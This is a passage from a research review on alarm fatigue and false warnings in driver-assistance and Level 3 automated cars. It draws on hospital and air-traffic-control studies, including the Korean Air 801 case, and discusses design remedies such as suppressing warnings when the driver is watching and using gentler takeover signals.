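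- **Speed limits:** Testers drive at least 2,000 km on public roads and measure accuracy both by distance and at each change of limit. The required 80% by distance is not strict, since Thatcham's worst car reached 91.3% on a different route.
- **Distraction:** Once a driver has acknowledged the first warning, the car may suppress later ones until the next journey, provided that it also has a way to intervene. Carmakers get no points for warning a driver who is looking at the mirrors or instruments, only for making the car's safety systems more sensitive in the meantime.

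None of these points depends on how many owners leave the systems on. Euro NCAP also aims to measure false driver-monitoring warnings on the road in about three years' time, according to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*.

Critics of compulsory warnings argue that drivers come to resent them, and that this resentment may spread to systems that work well. A driver who has to silence a mistaken speed warning every morning may start switching off lane keeping at the same time. Cox and colleagues found that cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on too. This fits the idea that drivers accept or reject such systems together, but it could also mean that some people like technology more than others.

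Some evidence suggests that resentment fades. Fleet managers in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* mostly said that their drivers were wary of speed assistance at first but accepted it more with experience. But managers may see the devices more favourably than their drivers do, and an employee who dislikes a device may not be free to remove it. Michael Passingham, a car expert at Which?, also learned to live with the systems after driving 11 cars in three months, even though some braked for crossroads that didn't exist.

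Neither side has data comparing how often owners of the same model switch a warning off when it comes back on at each start with how often they do so when it stays off. Without that comparison, the reset could be substantially reducing disuse or just adding a button press to every trip. It does at least protect people who borrow the car, and owners who switched the warning off in a bad mood and would otherwise forget to turn it back on.

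### Takeover requests and unused automation

A separate off switch for takeover requests would make no sense, because a driver who is reading has to know when to take over. Drivers can avoid the requests only by driving without the automation. Turning off a lane warning removes some protection, whereas an owner who stops using Level 3 returns to ordinary driving with the car's other warnings still available. That owner mainly loses the free time they paid for, and any safety advantage the automation has over their own driving.

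No one knows how many Level 3 owners have stopped using the automation because of its takeover requests, how many groundless requests it takes to make them stop, or whether frequent requests at motorway exits put drivers off more than rare, inexplicable ones. The closest figure concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Carscoops reports that in a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 UK motorists, commissioned by a car dealership group, 25.9% of owners who had the feature never switched it on. But these owners can't have given it up because of its warnings, since they never used it.

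The commuter in the earlier example gets about 450 takeover requests a year, a tenth of the lane warnings that a typical GM driver would get over 12,000 miles. The requests may not cause less resentment, though, because each one ends whatever the driver was doing, while a lane warning lasts a moment and usually requires nothing. A driver can also avoid the automation only in some places, for example on a route with long roadworks.

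Carmakers could measure this by using Flannagan and colleagues' method to record remotely how often drivers engage the automation before and after a groundless request. They would have to count how often drivers could have engaged it, as well as the hours of use. Otherwise, they could mistake an owner who met fewer traffic jams in August for one who had lost patience with the system.

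## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and aviation, and what carries over to cars

Nurses, anesthesiologists and air traffic controllers also silence or switch off warnings that are usually false, even though responding to warnings is part of their job. The evidence that false alarms slow their responses is less certain. Two studies of nurses by the same research group had conflicting results, and US air traffic controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower than those at facilities with fewer. Neither field closely matches cars, because a Level 3 driver gets far fewer warnings than a nurse and, unlike a controller, may not be watching when one comes.

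The hospital alarms described here come from monitors that track a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level. The aviation alerts warn that aircraft are too close to each other or to the ground. None of these alarms or alerts is a signal to take over from an automated system.

### How many hospital alarms are false

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units during March 2013. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms, but most were silent text messages. There were 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

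Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms because the heartbeat signal was very weak in most of the monitor's traces. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, at least about 80% of the others were too. The checked alarms made up only about 3% of the audible ones, so the share of all alarms that were false could be quite different.

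Staff can't always recognise a false alarm by looking at the screen. A patient's movement while brushing their teeth, for example, can produce a signal that resembles a lethal heart rhythm. The monitors recorded seven traces of the heart's electrical activity but displayed only two, and sometimes the only trace that showed a normal heartbeat was not one of them.

Many true alarms were useless as well. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those of one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. In Lees and Lee's terms, most of the other 156 alarms were unnecessary rather than false, since the monitors had detected something real.

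Poor alarm settings added to the noise. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. About half of them sounded because the patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute and the limit was 130. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150.

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* describes a newborn unit in Kenya where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding an alarm would have prevented most of them, but it would also have delayed warnings of real emergencies. A car could not delay an unplanned takeover request that long, because the driver may have only ten seconds to act.

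### Measured delays and the label "alarm fatigue"

Hospital researchers use the term alarm fatigue for the loss of sensitivity they expect in staff who hear very many alarms. In practice the term covers several things, including slow responses, disabled alarms and a feeling of exhaustion. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, there is no consensus on how to measure alarm fatigue, and evidence is lacking on how closely it depends on the number of alarms.

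Some researchers measure alarm fatigue with questionnaires. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports a 2024 survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month presumably heard more alarms, but their alarm fatigue did not differ significantly from that of nurses who worked fewer days. The survey was small enough to miss a moderate difference. A nurse can also be sick of alarms and still respond to every one, so only measured responses can show whether alarms slow people down.

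In 2010, the press reported a patient's death that drew attention to the problem. As Drew and colleagues recount, a monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. A federal agency concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The staff may not have noticed the alarms, or they may have heard them, assumed they were false and forgotten them.

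Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, noted that there was little empirical evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals and tried to measure it. They filmed 36 nurses during 40 sessions at a children's hospital, with up to six cameras in the patient's room. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had required no action.

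| Unit | Alarms in the previous two hours that required no action | Median response time | Time by which nurses had responded to 75% of alarms | Response time in the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
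| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In the model, response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward from the lowest group to the highest. But the median response time on the ward was slightly shorter in the highest group, so the delay there came from the slowest responses. Nurses responded to half of the alarms within about eight minutes, but a quarter went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

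The study can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delays, because it was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was. And because the researchers counted alarms from the same patient, slow responses may reflect sensible learning. A nurse who has checked on a child four times in two hours and found nothing wrong has good reason to finish another task first. The text messages nurses received gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so nothing in them suggested that the next alarm was different.

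A larger study led by Bonafide did not confirm the effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms. Only 50 of these, or 0.4%, required action. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that response time did not depend on how many alarms in the previous two hours had required no action. This is evidence against the earlier result for the ward, but weaker evidence about intensive care, because the study took place on a children's medical unit.

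Other factors made a large difference to how long nurses took:

- 1.2 minutes for an alarm that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 for other alarms
- 3.5 minutes for nurses with one patient, compared with 10.6 for those with more than two
- 4.4 minutes for nurses with less than a year's experience, compared with 8.8 for the others
- 5.5 minutes if earlier alarms had required intervention, compared with 10.7 if they had not
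- 6.3 minutes if no family was in the room, compared with 11.7 if family was present

The researchers suggest that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening emergency. This resembles the trade-off described earlier for drivers. If 0.4% of alarms require action, a nurse should respond as long as ignoring a real emergency is more than about 234 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit. A child's death is surely worse than that, but a visit may also take the nurse away from another sick child. Nurses are also usually deciding when to go rather than whether to.

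Two hours may be too short to reveal the effect of false alarms. Experienced nurses responded more slowly, which would fit a gradual decline over months or years. Those nurses may also have learned which alarms can wait, or had more demanding patients.

Staff in emergency departments seem to respond quickly to the most serious alarms even when there are many others. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed two months of alarms at three Swedish hospitals, where there were 10 to 18 alarms per nurse per hour. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm on the monitor and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. With 120 more alarms an hour, about double the usual number in the two busier departments, the time would rise by about 1 second for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones.

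The difference is partly technical, because a low-severity alarm stops by itself when the patient's readings return to normal. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were true. But the measurements suggest that two views from their staff interviews can both be right. Some staff described delays caused by frequent alarms, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most serious ones.

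Nurses may respond slowly after many alarms because they no longer notice the sound, think the alarm is probably false, or are busy. In the studies, nurses responded faster when earlier alarms had required intervention, as Breznitz's participants did after a real shock. If the nurses had simply stopped noticing the sound, true alarms should have dulled their response as much as false ones. Judgement and workload therefore explain the results better than a loss of sensitivity does. A driver who gets two takeover requests a day is unlikely to stop noticing the sound, but can still come to believe that the requests are usually false.

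If false alarms cause delays, reducing them should speed up responses, but there is little direct evidence of this. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adjusting alarm limits and preparing patients' skin for the electrodes reduced heart alarms by 9 to 50%, but fewer alarms do not necessarily mean faster responses. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in one intensive care unit where, as the title indicates, new default settings and standard training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Only 24 nurses completed the surveys both before and after.

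Training may help somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterward. They still silenced, deactivated, ignored or were slow to answer more than half. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other reasons for the improvement. A better test would reduce false alarms in randomly chosen units and time the responses to true ones.

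### Controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic controllers also get many unnecessary warnings. A conflict alert sounds when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and another alert warns that an aircraft is too low. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) estimated how many of these alerts were unnecessary.

| Type of facility | Unnecessary conflict alerts | Unnecessary low-altitude warnings |
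|---|---|---|
| En route, for aircraft between airports | 62% | 91% |
| Terminal, for aircraft near airports | 44% | 61% |

These estimates depend partly on how often and when controllers responded. If a controller wrongly ignored an alert, the researchers may have counted it as unnecessary, so the figures can't show whether controllers had become less responsive.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to test whether false alerts lead controllers to miss true ones or respond to them late. They used the aircraft's movements to determine whether each alert was true, whether and how soon the controller had responded, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with a higher share of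 false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true ones, or more cases in which aircraft came too close.

This is probably because controllers did not depend on the alert. Their job is to watch the traffic on a screen, and they often acted before the alert sounded. A false alert can annoy a controller who is already following both aircraft, but it is unlikely to delay a decision the controller has already made.

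The comparison could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect because it covered only five facilities, with about 260 true alerts among them. The controllers also had good reason to take the alerts seriously, since more than half were true.

In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, student pilots complied slightly less when the alert gave more false alarms. They took about a second longer to respond, but only when the joystick task was easy or the alert had an extra level for uncertain conflicts. Across all conditions, they were not significantly slower. A separate analysis of response times suggested that compliance increased with an ordinary two-level alert.

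The pilots also had less opportunity than controllers to anticipate a conflict, because the joystick task drew their eyes away from the traffic. Someone who has been looking elsewhere and doubts an alert can be slow to respond, because they still have to check the situation. But a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and there were about four alerts a minute, far more than a driver would get. Most of the alerts were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn that the small cry-wolf effect could grow in systems where most alerts are false.

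### Professionals switch warnings off too

The evidence that professionals disable warnings is clearer than the evidence that false alarms slow them down. Stoelting (2004), in *APSF Stresses Use of Audible Monitor Alarms*, described silencing alarms as routine among anesthesiologists, citing a 1999 paper by Block and colleagues. An anesthesiologist stays with the patient during an operation and already knows about the cause of many alarms. Other alarms don't reflect a real change in the patient's condition. But Stoelting also cited a report on 1,000 anesthetic incidents in which alarms were among the most important factors that limited harm, so doctors who silence every alarm lose some useful ones.

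False alarms seem to be a major reason why people disable medical alarms. VDE Verlag (2016), summarizing a technical document on medical alarms, gives the large number of false alarms as the leading reason. In a hospital described in *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, observers saw nurses turn alarms off or set extreme limits to reduce the beeping. About half of the caregivers surveyed said they had not heard an alarm during their child's stay.

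Air traffic controllers may disable a warning even if it is rare. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months of traffic in West African upper airspace, or about one a day. Of these alerts, 313 (99.4%) were false. In 229 cases there was only one aircraft, which usually appeared twice because data from radar and from the aircraft's own transmitter did not match. In another 29 cases there was no aircraft.

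Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 27% said they inhibited these alerts, while the others said they analysed each one before acknowledging it. Almost three-quarters said the false alerts increased their workload. The researchers found no incidents during the 11 months, perhaps because controllers anticipated conflicts and had other, more accurate alerts. But the survey suggests that people can stop using a warning that comes only once a day if it is almost always wrong.

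An organisation can also disable a warning for everyone. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 crashed on the approach to Guam's airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to *Boeing 747-300* by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Guam's radar system could warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but the FAA had disabled this warning in almost all of the airspace. It did so to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts, according to *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a document from the investigation.

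Software settings prepared in March 1993 had limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. This ring covers less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and an aircraft about to land would be much closer in, where the warning was off.

In its official report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the captain's approach and to the other two crew members' failure to monitor it effectively. It also named the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning and the agency's inadequate management of the system as contributing factors. Even with the warning on, a controller would have had to notice it and alert the crew in time.

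The Guam case is an example of disuse rather than a cry-wolf effect, because the warning never sounded and controllers had no chance to ignore it. A carmaker could make a similar mistake if it responded to complaints by making the conditions for a takeover request too narrow. Drivers might not learn about the change until the car failed to warn them.

### Which conditions match a Level 3 car

The table compares the conditions that are most likely to affect how people respond to false warnings.

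| Condition | Hospital | Air traffic control | Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of warnings | About 8 an hour per intensive care bed | About one conflict alert a day in the West African study | About two requests per working day for the commuter in the earlier example |
| View of the hazard | Often none until the nurse reaches the patient | Traffic on the screen | None until the driver looks up, and sometimes not even then |
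| Training and duty | Trained staff on duty | Trained staff on duty | Ordinary drivers, who may do something else |
| Backup | Colleagues | Pilots and other alerts | The car's automatic stop |
| Time to respond | From seconds to many minutes, depending on the alarm | Short after an alert, but controllers often act earlier | Normally at least ten seconds |
| Switching off | Staff silence alarms or change their limits | Controllers or their employers inhibit alerts | Only by not using the automation |

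A nurse with two intensive care patients would hear about 187 alarms from them in a 12-hour shift. It would take the commuter five months to get that many takeover requests. But at the median rate in the GM field test, someone driving at 50 mph would get about 19 lane warnings an hour, roughly as many alarms as a nurse gets in the busiest Swedish emergency department. Research on large numbers of alarms therefore applies better to lane warnings than to takeover requests, even though a commuter may spend only an hour a day in the car.

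Rare takeover requests can still lose credibility if they are usually groundless, as the West African alerts did. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers may also disregard other alerts that sound the same as one that is often false. Similarly, a driver who has heard a chime at every lane marking could pay less attention to a takeover request that sounds like it.

The driver's view of the road affects which aviation findings apply. A Level 2 driver who is paying attention resembles the controller, because both can see a problem develop and act before the warning. A Level 3 driver watching a film is more like a nurse in another room, though looking up is much quicker than walking to a patient. After a sensor failure, looking up may not help. The controllers' results therefore have little bearing on unexpected takeover requests, but they may apply to a takeover at a motorway exit that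 the driver knows is coming.

Being able to see the hazard can't fully explain why the controllers showed no cry-wolf effect, because Lees and Lee's drivers could also see the road and still responded less after false collision warnings. Only 29% of those drivers' warnings were true, compared with 53% of the controllers' alerts. The controllers also had professional training, and their false alerts came during their daily work rather than in a half-hour experiment.

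Professional duty probably makes people more willing to respond to a doubtful warning. A nurse or air traffic controller may have to explain why they ignored an alarm, whereas a driver rarely has to explain a slow takeover unless there is a crash. Professionals have still disabled warnings they find useless. Drivers have less training and fewer obligations, so carmakers have little reason to expect them to be more patient with such warnings.

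Having other people available to respond to an alarm can improve safety, but it can also slow each person's response. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments described alarms as a shared responsibility, and one physician said that colleagues may not react because they assume the alarm is someone else's problem. Nurses in the larger children's hospital study took almost twice as long to respond when family was in the room, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help.

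A Level 3 driver is usually the only person who can take over, which removes that uncertainty. But a driver who knows that the car will stop by itself could delay in a similar way.

The hospital studies give a reason to look for delays in cars, but they can't predict how long those delays would be. In the smaller children's hospital study, the modelled response time in intensive care was 5.7 minutes longer in the group with the most alarms than in the group with the fewest. That difference is 34 times the ten seconds a driver normally has to take over. Much of a nurse's response time may go to finishing another task and getting to the room, while a driver only has to put down a phone and look up. There is also no good basis for assuming the same proportional increase, which would turn a two-second takeover into a six-second one.

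Disuse is more likely to carry over, because people have disabled warnings in all three fields under very different conditions. According to Stoelting, the organisation that accredits US hospitals suggested policies to prevent staff from turning alarms off. Drivers already can't turn off takeover requests, but unlike nurses, who still have to look after the patient, they can avoid the warnings by leaving the automation off.

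## Ways to keep warnings both heeded and tolerated

If carmakers can't rely on drivers' patience, they have to give fewer needless warnings or make the rest less annoying. The best-measured remedy is to warn only drivers who have looked away from the road, which removed 88% of the lane warnings in one test car. This doesn't work for takeover requests, because even a driver who is watching the road has to take the wheel. For planned takeovers, an early and gentle announcement looks promising. Unexpected takeovers are harder because, without better sensors or maps, the ways to reduce false requests also delay or lose some true ones.

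### Stricter thresholds and longer checks

A designer can always cut false alarms by raising the threshold and accepting more misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 situations, this added few misses, but that example assumed a very sensitive system.

Catching events without raising false alarms is harder for software that has to judge people as well as roads. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring*, describe TriDrive, which tracks the driver, the car and the traffic and warns drivers who should be paying attention. Human raters decided which moments deserved a warning. In manual driving, one version of the software caught 33% of these events at 10 false alarms an hour and 29% at 4.7, but less than 1% at 1.3. These figures come from only 20 events, and the 95% interval for the 33% runs from 9 to 72%, so they can't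 show how far a designer should reduce false alarms.

Another way is to delay the warning until the evidence has lasted for a short time. Suppose the software checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects a hazard in 1% of harmless checks. Five errors in a row would occur far more often than the one in ten billion tries expected if errors were independent, because the same glare or seam of tar appears in one image after another. Waiting half a second would still remove brief errors, such as those on a bend when the car points for an instant at a roadside object. It would not help when a digital map still lists cleared roadworks, since that error can last for days.

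The half-second check delays the warning, and a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters if the driver has ten seconds to respond, but it uses up a sixth of a three-second warning. The check can also cause missed warnings. If the camera loses worn lane markings and finds them again several times a second, the evidence may never last long enough to trigger a request.

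### Staying silent when the driver is watching

A car can also check the driver before it warns. LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues (2008), in *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype*, tested a car with a camera on the steering column that measured which way the driver's head was turned. The lane warning sounded only if the driver's head had been turned away for two continuous seconds.

The collision warning instead used the same measurement to adjust its timing. Its software normally allowed 2.6 seconds for a driver to start braking. It allowed less time if the driver was looking ahead, so the warning came later, and more if the driver had looked away for more than about a second, so the warning came earlier.

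Twelve drivers took the car along an 86-mile public route, and eleven completed it both with and without head tracking. With head tracking, lane warnings fell from 9.0 to 1.0 per 100 miles and collision warnings from 6.0 to 2.4. A short delay removed most of the collision warnings. Eleven warnings sounded later, but 53 never sounded, often because the driver had braked in the meantime or one of the cars had moved out of the way.

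To find out whether this could suppress useful warnings, LeBlanc and colleagues re-examined 30 collision warnings from an earlier field test that analysts had judged potentially useful. The new rule would probably have delayed 16 of them and brought one forward, and its effect on the other 13 was unclear. The loss may be small, because on a second look only eight of the 30 clearly had the potential to improve safety. Drivers run into the car ahead about once in 117 years of driving, and the field test covered about eight years with the warnings on, so probably none of the 30 events would have ended in a crash. But the test was far too small to show what a delay would do in a real emergency.

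Drowsiness is a more obvious problem, because a driver can face the road while nearly asleep. The researchers therefore suggest adding a separate drowsiness detector.

The remaining warnings were no more justified than the suppressed ones. All ten remaining lane warnings went to drivers who were watching the road. In eight cases the head tracker failed to detect that the driver had looked ahead, and in the other two the driver's head was turned towards a mirror while their eyes kept returning to the road. Drivers are also more likely to look away when the road ahead is clear, so a larger share of the collision warnings that pass the filter may be false. This kind of suppression reduces annoyance by giving fewer warnings, but drivers who judge the system by how often it is right may trust it no more than before.

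When asked directly, the drivers had no clear preference for either version, though they favoured head tracking on more of the individual questions. They spent only about two hours with each version, so they had little time to grow tired of the extra warnings.

A driver who is looking at the road may not need a lane warning, but still has to know that the car is about to stop driving, so the car can't suppress a takeover request in the same way. At most, it could use the driver's gaze to choose the opening sound, soft for someone looking ahead and stronger for someone watching a film. The United Nations regulation would still require the request to escalate within four seconds. Suppression suits Level 2 reminders and requests to monitor the road, because a driver who is already watching is doing what they ask.

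### Better-judged warnings can still annoy

TriDrive bases its warnings on the traffic as well as the driver. A driver who glances at a phone at a red light may not need a warning, but does need one if the car starts to creep towards the one in front. In September 2026, 14 people compared TriDrive's warnings with those of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. They drove the same route with each system in their own cars, without knowing which was which, and rated the warnings from 1 to 7. None of the warnings were takeover requests.

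| Rating | Average difference, TriDrive minus openpilot | Higher for TriDrive | Equal | Lower for TriDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | +1.79 | 10 people | 3 | 1 |
| Timeliness | +2.67 | 8 people | 4 | 0 |
| Annoyance | +1.17 | 6 people | 6 | 0 |

Two people are missing from each of the last two rows because they did not rate both systems. Overall, seven preferred TriDrive, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference.

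The four who preferred openpilot all rated TriDrive's warnings at least as appropriate as openpilot's, but the three who rated both systems for annoyance all found TriDrive more annoying. A driver can apparently agree that a warning fits the situation and still not want it. Owners of GM cars similarly switched off lane warnings whose cause they could see.

Wang and colleagues attribute the annoyance to the frequency and loudness of TriDrive's warnings, which some participants mentioned. This is plausible, but they lack a complete comparison of how many warnings each driver received from the two systems, so it is unclear whether drivers would have liked the same warnings if they had come less often.

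### How many false alarms drivers accept

The best evidence on an acceptable rate of false alarms is 30 years old. For *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance* (1996), Lerner, Dekker and colleagues installed an alarm in the cars of 15 people for nine weeks. It sounded at random while they drove to work or ran errands, and the driver then had to look at a small light on the far side of the windscreen. Pressing a button earned the driver $4 if the light was blinking, which meant the alarm was real, but cost the driver money if the light was off, which meant it was false.

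Most alarms were a rapid beep at 75 decibels, but for one week a male voice repeated "check light". The rate of false alarms changed every one to three weeks. There were also three real alarms in the first eight hours of driving each week, so the share of real alarms in those hours can be calculated.

| False alarms | Average number in eight hours | Share of alarms that were real | Average acceptability |
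|---|---|---|---|
| Four an hour, beep | 32 | 9% | Below the midpoint |
| One an hour, voice | 8 | 27% | Below the midpoint |
| One an hour, beep | 8 | 27% | Above the midpoint |
| One every four hours, beep | 2 | 60% | Above the midpoint |
| One every eight hours, beep | 1 | 75% | Above the midpoint |

Lerner and colleagues conclude that a beep of this kind should not give false alarms much more than once an hour, and that even this rate may be too high for many drivers. Cutting the rate from one every four hours to one every eight made little difference. The collision warning field test described earlier had 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles, or about one every four and a half hours at 50 mph, which would fall within the tolerated range.

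The study's design can't show whether drivers minded the number of false alarms or the low share of warnings that were real, because both changed together. A carmaker needs to know which, because suppressing warnings to attentive drivers is enough only if the number matters. If the share matters, the remaining warnings also have to be correct more often.

Annoyance also varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. A third of the drivers gave annoyance ratings averaging 2 or less on a scale from 1 to 9, but in the most annoying conditions, 40 to 50% of ratings were 5 ("tolerable") or higher.

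Lerner and colleagues' drivers found the voice about as annoying once an hour as the beep four times an hour, whereas people in the online survey found spoken takeover requests much more acceptable than a horn. The results may differ because the survey participants heard each voice only briefly, while the drivers heard theirs for a week, and "check light" was no use to them when the light was off. A spoken request may therefore suit a rare sensor failure better than a motorway exit the driver takes every evening.

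People answer differently when they only imagine the errors. For *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment*, Patibandla and Greer (2025) asked 115 US residents what false positive rate they would accept from a system that detects drunk drivers. About 30% were comfortable with a rate of 10%, while 24% expected no errors. Respondents who trusted such systems more tended to accept more mistakes.

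It is hard to know what the respondents took 10% to mean. If it means one in ten sober trips, someone who makes two such trips on each of 220 working days would get 44 false alarms a year. If it means one in ten alarms, the system would be correct more often than most of the warnings described so far. Being taken for a drunk driver is also worse than hearing a needless beep, particularly if the car then won't start.

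How much drivers tolerate an alarm in use can differ from what they said they would tolerate, even when the question was clear. Lerner and colleagues saw no reason to believe that people can accurately predict how annoyed they will be. Annoyance depends on what the alarm interrupts, who else is in the car and what sort of day the driver is having. Drivers in their study said that passengers mimicked the alarm's voice and that people in neighbouring cars gave them odd looks when the windows were open. Experience can also increase tolerance, since some drivers said that the alarms became routine.

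Even these drivers probably tolerated more than an owner would, because they were being paid and knew that the equipment would be removed after nine weeks. The alarm also required only a glance at a light. A false takeover request makes the driver put down a book and drive, so one every few hours could be too many.

### Signals that admit doubt

A car could indicate how likely a danger is instead of staying silent when the evidence is weak. A likelihood alarm has one signal for a possible danger and another for a probable one. Drivers can then respond at once to a probable danger without treating every possible one as an emergency.

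In the example of 10,000 situations, suppose the car gives a strong signal when the evidence exceeds the very strict threshold and a mild one when it exceeds only the lenient threshold. The driver would get about 9 strong signals, 92% of them true, and 101 mild ones, 2% of them true. The strong signal would justify an immediate response. But about two of the ten real hazards would produce only the mild signal, and obeying it makes sense only if ignoring a true request is more than about 52 times as bad as taking over needlessly. Drivers would probably learn to ignore the mild signal, so the cry-wolf effect would persist there.

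Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. People did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers came from a signal or from noise, and an automatic monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers found that such alarms can help people divide their attention between the tasks and use the information in their decisions, without necessarily adding to the load on their attention. This supports likelihood alarms as an aid to busy people, but the study didn't test whether people who have stopped believing an alarm will start to respond again.

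Later cockpit experiments were less encouraging. In Colcombe's dissertation on traffic alerts, people did a tracking or memory task while an alert warned them of conflicting aircraft. They did worse at these tasks when the alert had a higher false alarm rate, and a three-stage alert did not make up for the loss. The dissertation also casts doubt on the result described earlier that pilots did better at a joystick task when a lower alert threshold gave them more false alarms but fewer misses.

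A takeover request is hard to make tentative, because the driver either has to drive or doesn't. A car can instead ask the driver to monitor the road, then request a takeover if the danger proves real. In Lu and colleagues' simulator study, drivers preferred this sequence and responded faster, even though three of the five monitoring requests were not followed by a takeover request. A monitoring request may work better than a mild takeover request because the driver can respond to it with a glance.

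### Gentler sounds for planned takeovers

If a car can predict a handover, it can prepare the driver gradually. *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, 2017) tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator. In some drives, they transcribed a video or filled in a calendar on a phone. A voice announced the end of automation one second before it happened. In some conditions, beeps began 20 seconds before that announcement, either in three separate bursts or as a pulse that grew steadily faster.

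| Measure | No early beeps | Three bursts | Quickening pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road before the 20-second period, with the phone task | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Time looking at the road during the 20 seconds, with the phone task | 23% | 49% | 54% |
| First responses slower than 0.6 seconds, out of 48 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Unsafe takeovers, out of 96 | 13 | 13 | 8 |

Drivers looked up and put the phone task aside sooner with early beeps. The evidence that they drove more safely is weaker. The bursts did not reduce the number of unsafe takeovers, and chance could easily explain the difference between 13 and 8.

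The drivers also relied on the beeps. When they knew beeps would come, they looked at the road about half as often before the 20-second period. That is reasonable and makes the automation more useful, but it leaves them less prepared if the early signal fails or something unexpected happens first.

Half of the drivers preferred the quickening pulse and half the bursts, which some found less disruptive. More people gave the pulse high ratings for annoyance and disruption, although some gave it low ones. Kim, Happee and van Egmond (2023) overstate the certainty of both findings when they say in *Beyond Beeps* that early pulses were safer but annoyed drivers.

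One proposal is to announce a planned takeover with familiar driving sounds. A car can use noise cancellation to keep the cabin quiet while it drives itself, then let the road noise return as the takeover approaches. Drivers already know what road noise means, so they don't have to learn a new signal. The change has to be noticeable over music or conversation, so the car may also have to turn down the music.

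Kim, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2025) tested this in a driving simulator, in an article also called *Beyond Beeps*. For scheduled takeovers, they turned down the background music, amplified the road noise or did both. These soundscapes improved reaction time, situational awareness and acceptance without annoying drivers. Combining the two changes made drivers especially aware and responsive.

This is the most promising result for commuters who hear a request at every motorway exit, because it makes each announcement less annoying without reducing their number. It is also fairly safe to try, as long as the ordinary takeover request still follows for a driver who doesn't notice the change. A driver with hearing loss might not notice it, and someone who rides in silence has no music to dim. A simulator session also doesn't show whether people will still notice the road noise after several hundred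 exits. The method doesn't help with a sudden sensor failure, when there is no time to change the sound gradually.

### Restoring compliance after false alarms

Some drivers will already have learned to doubt takeover requests. In *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect* (1995), Bliss, Dunn and Fuller studied whether people respond to alarms more often when the alarms are more urgent or when people are told how reliable they are.

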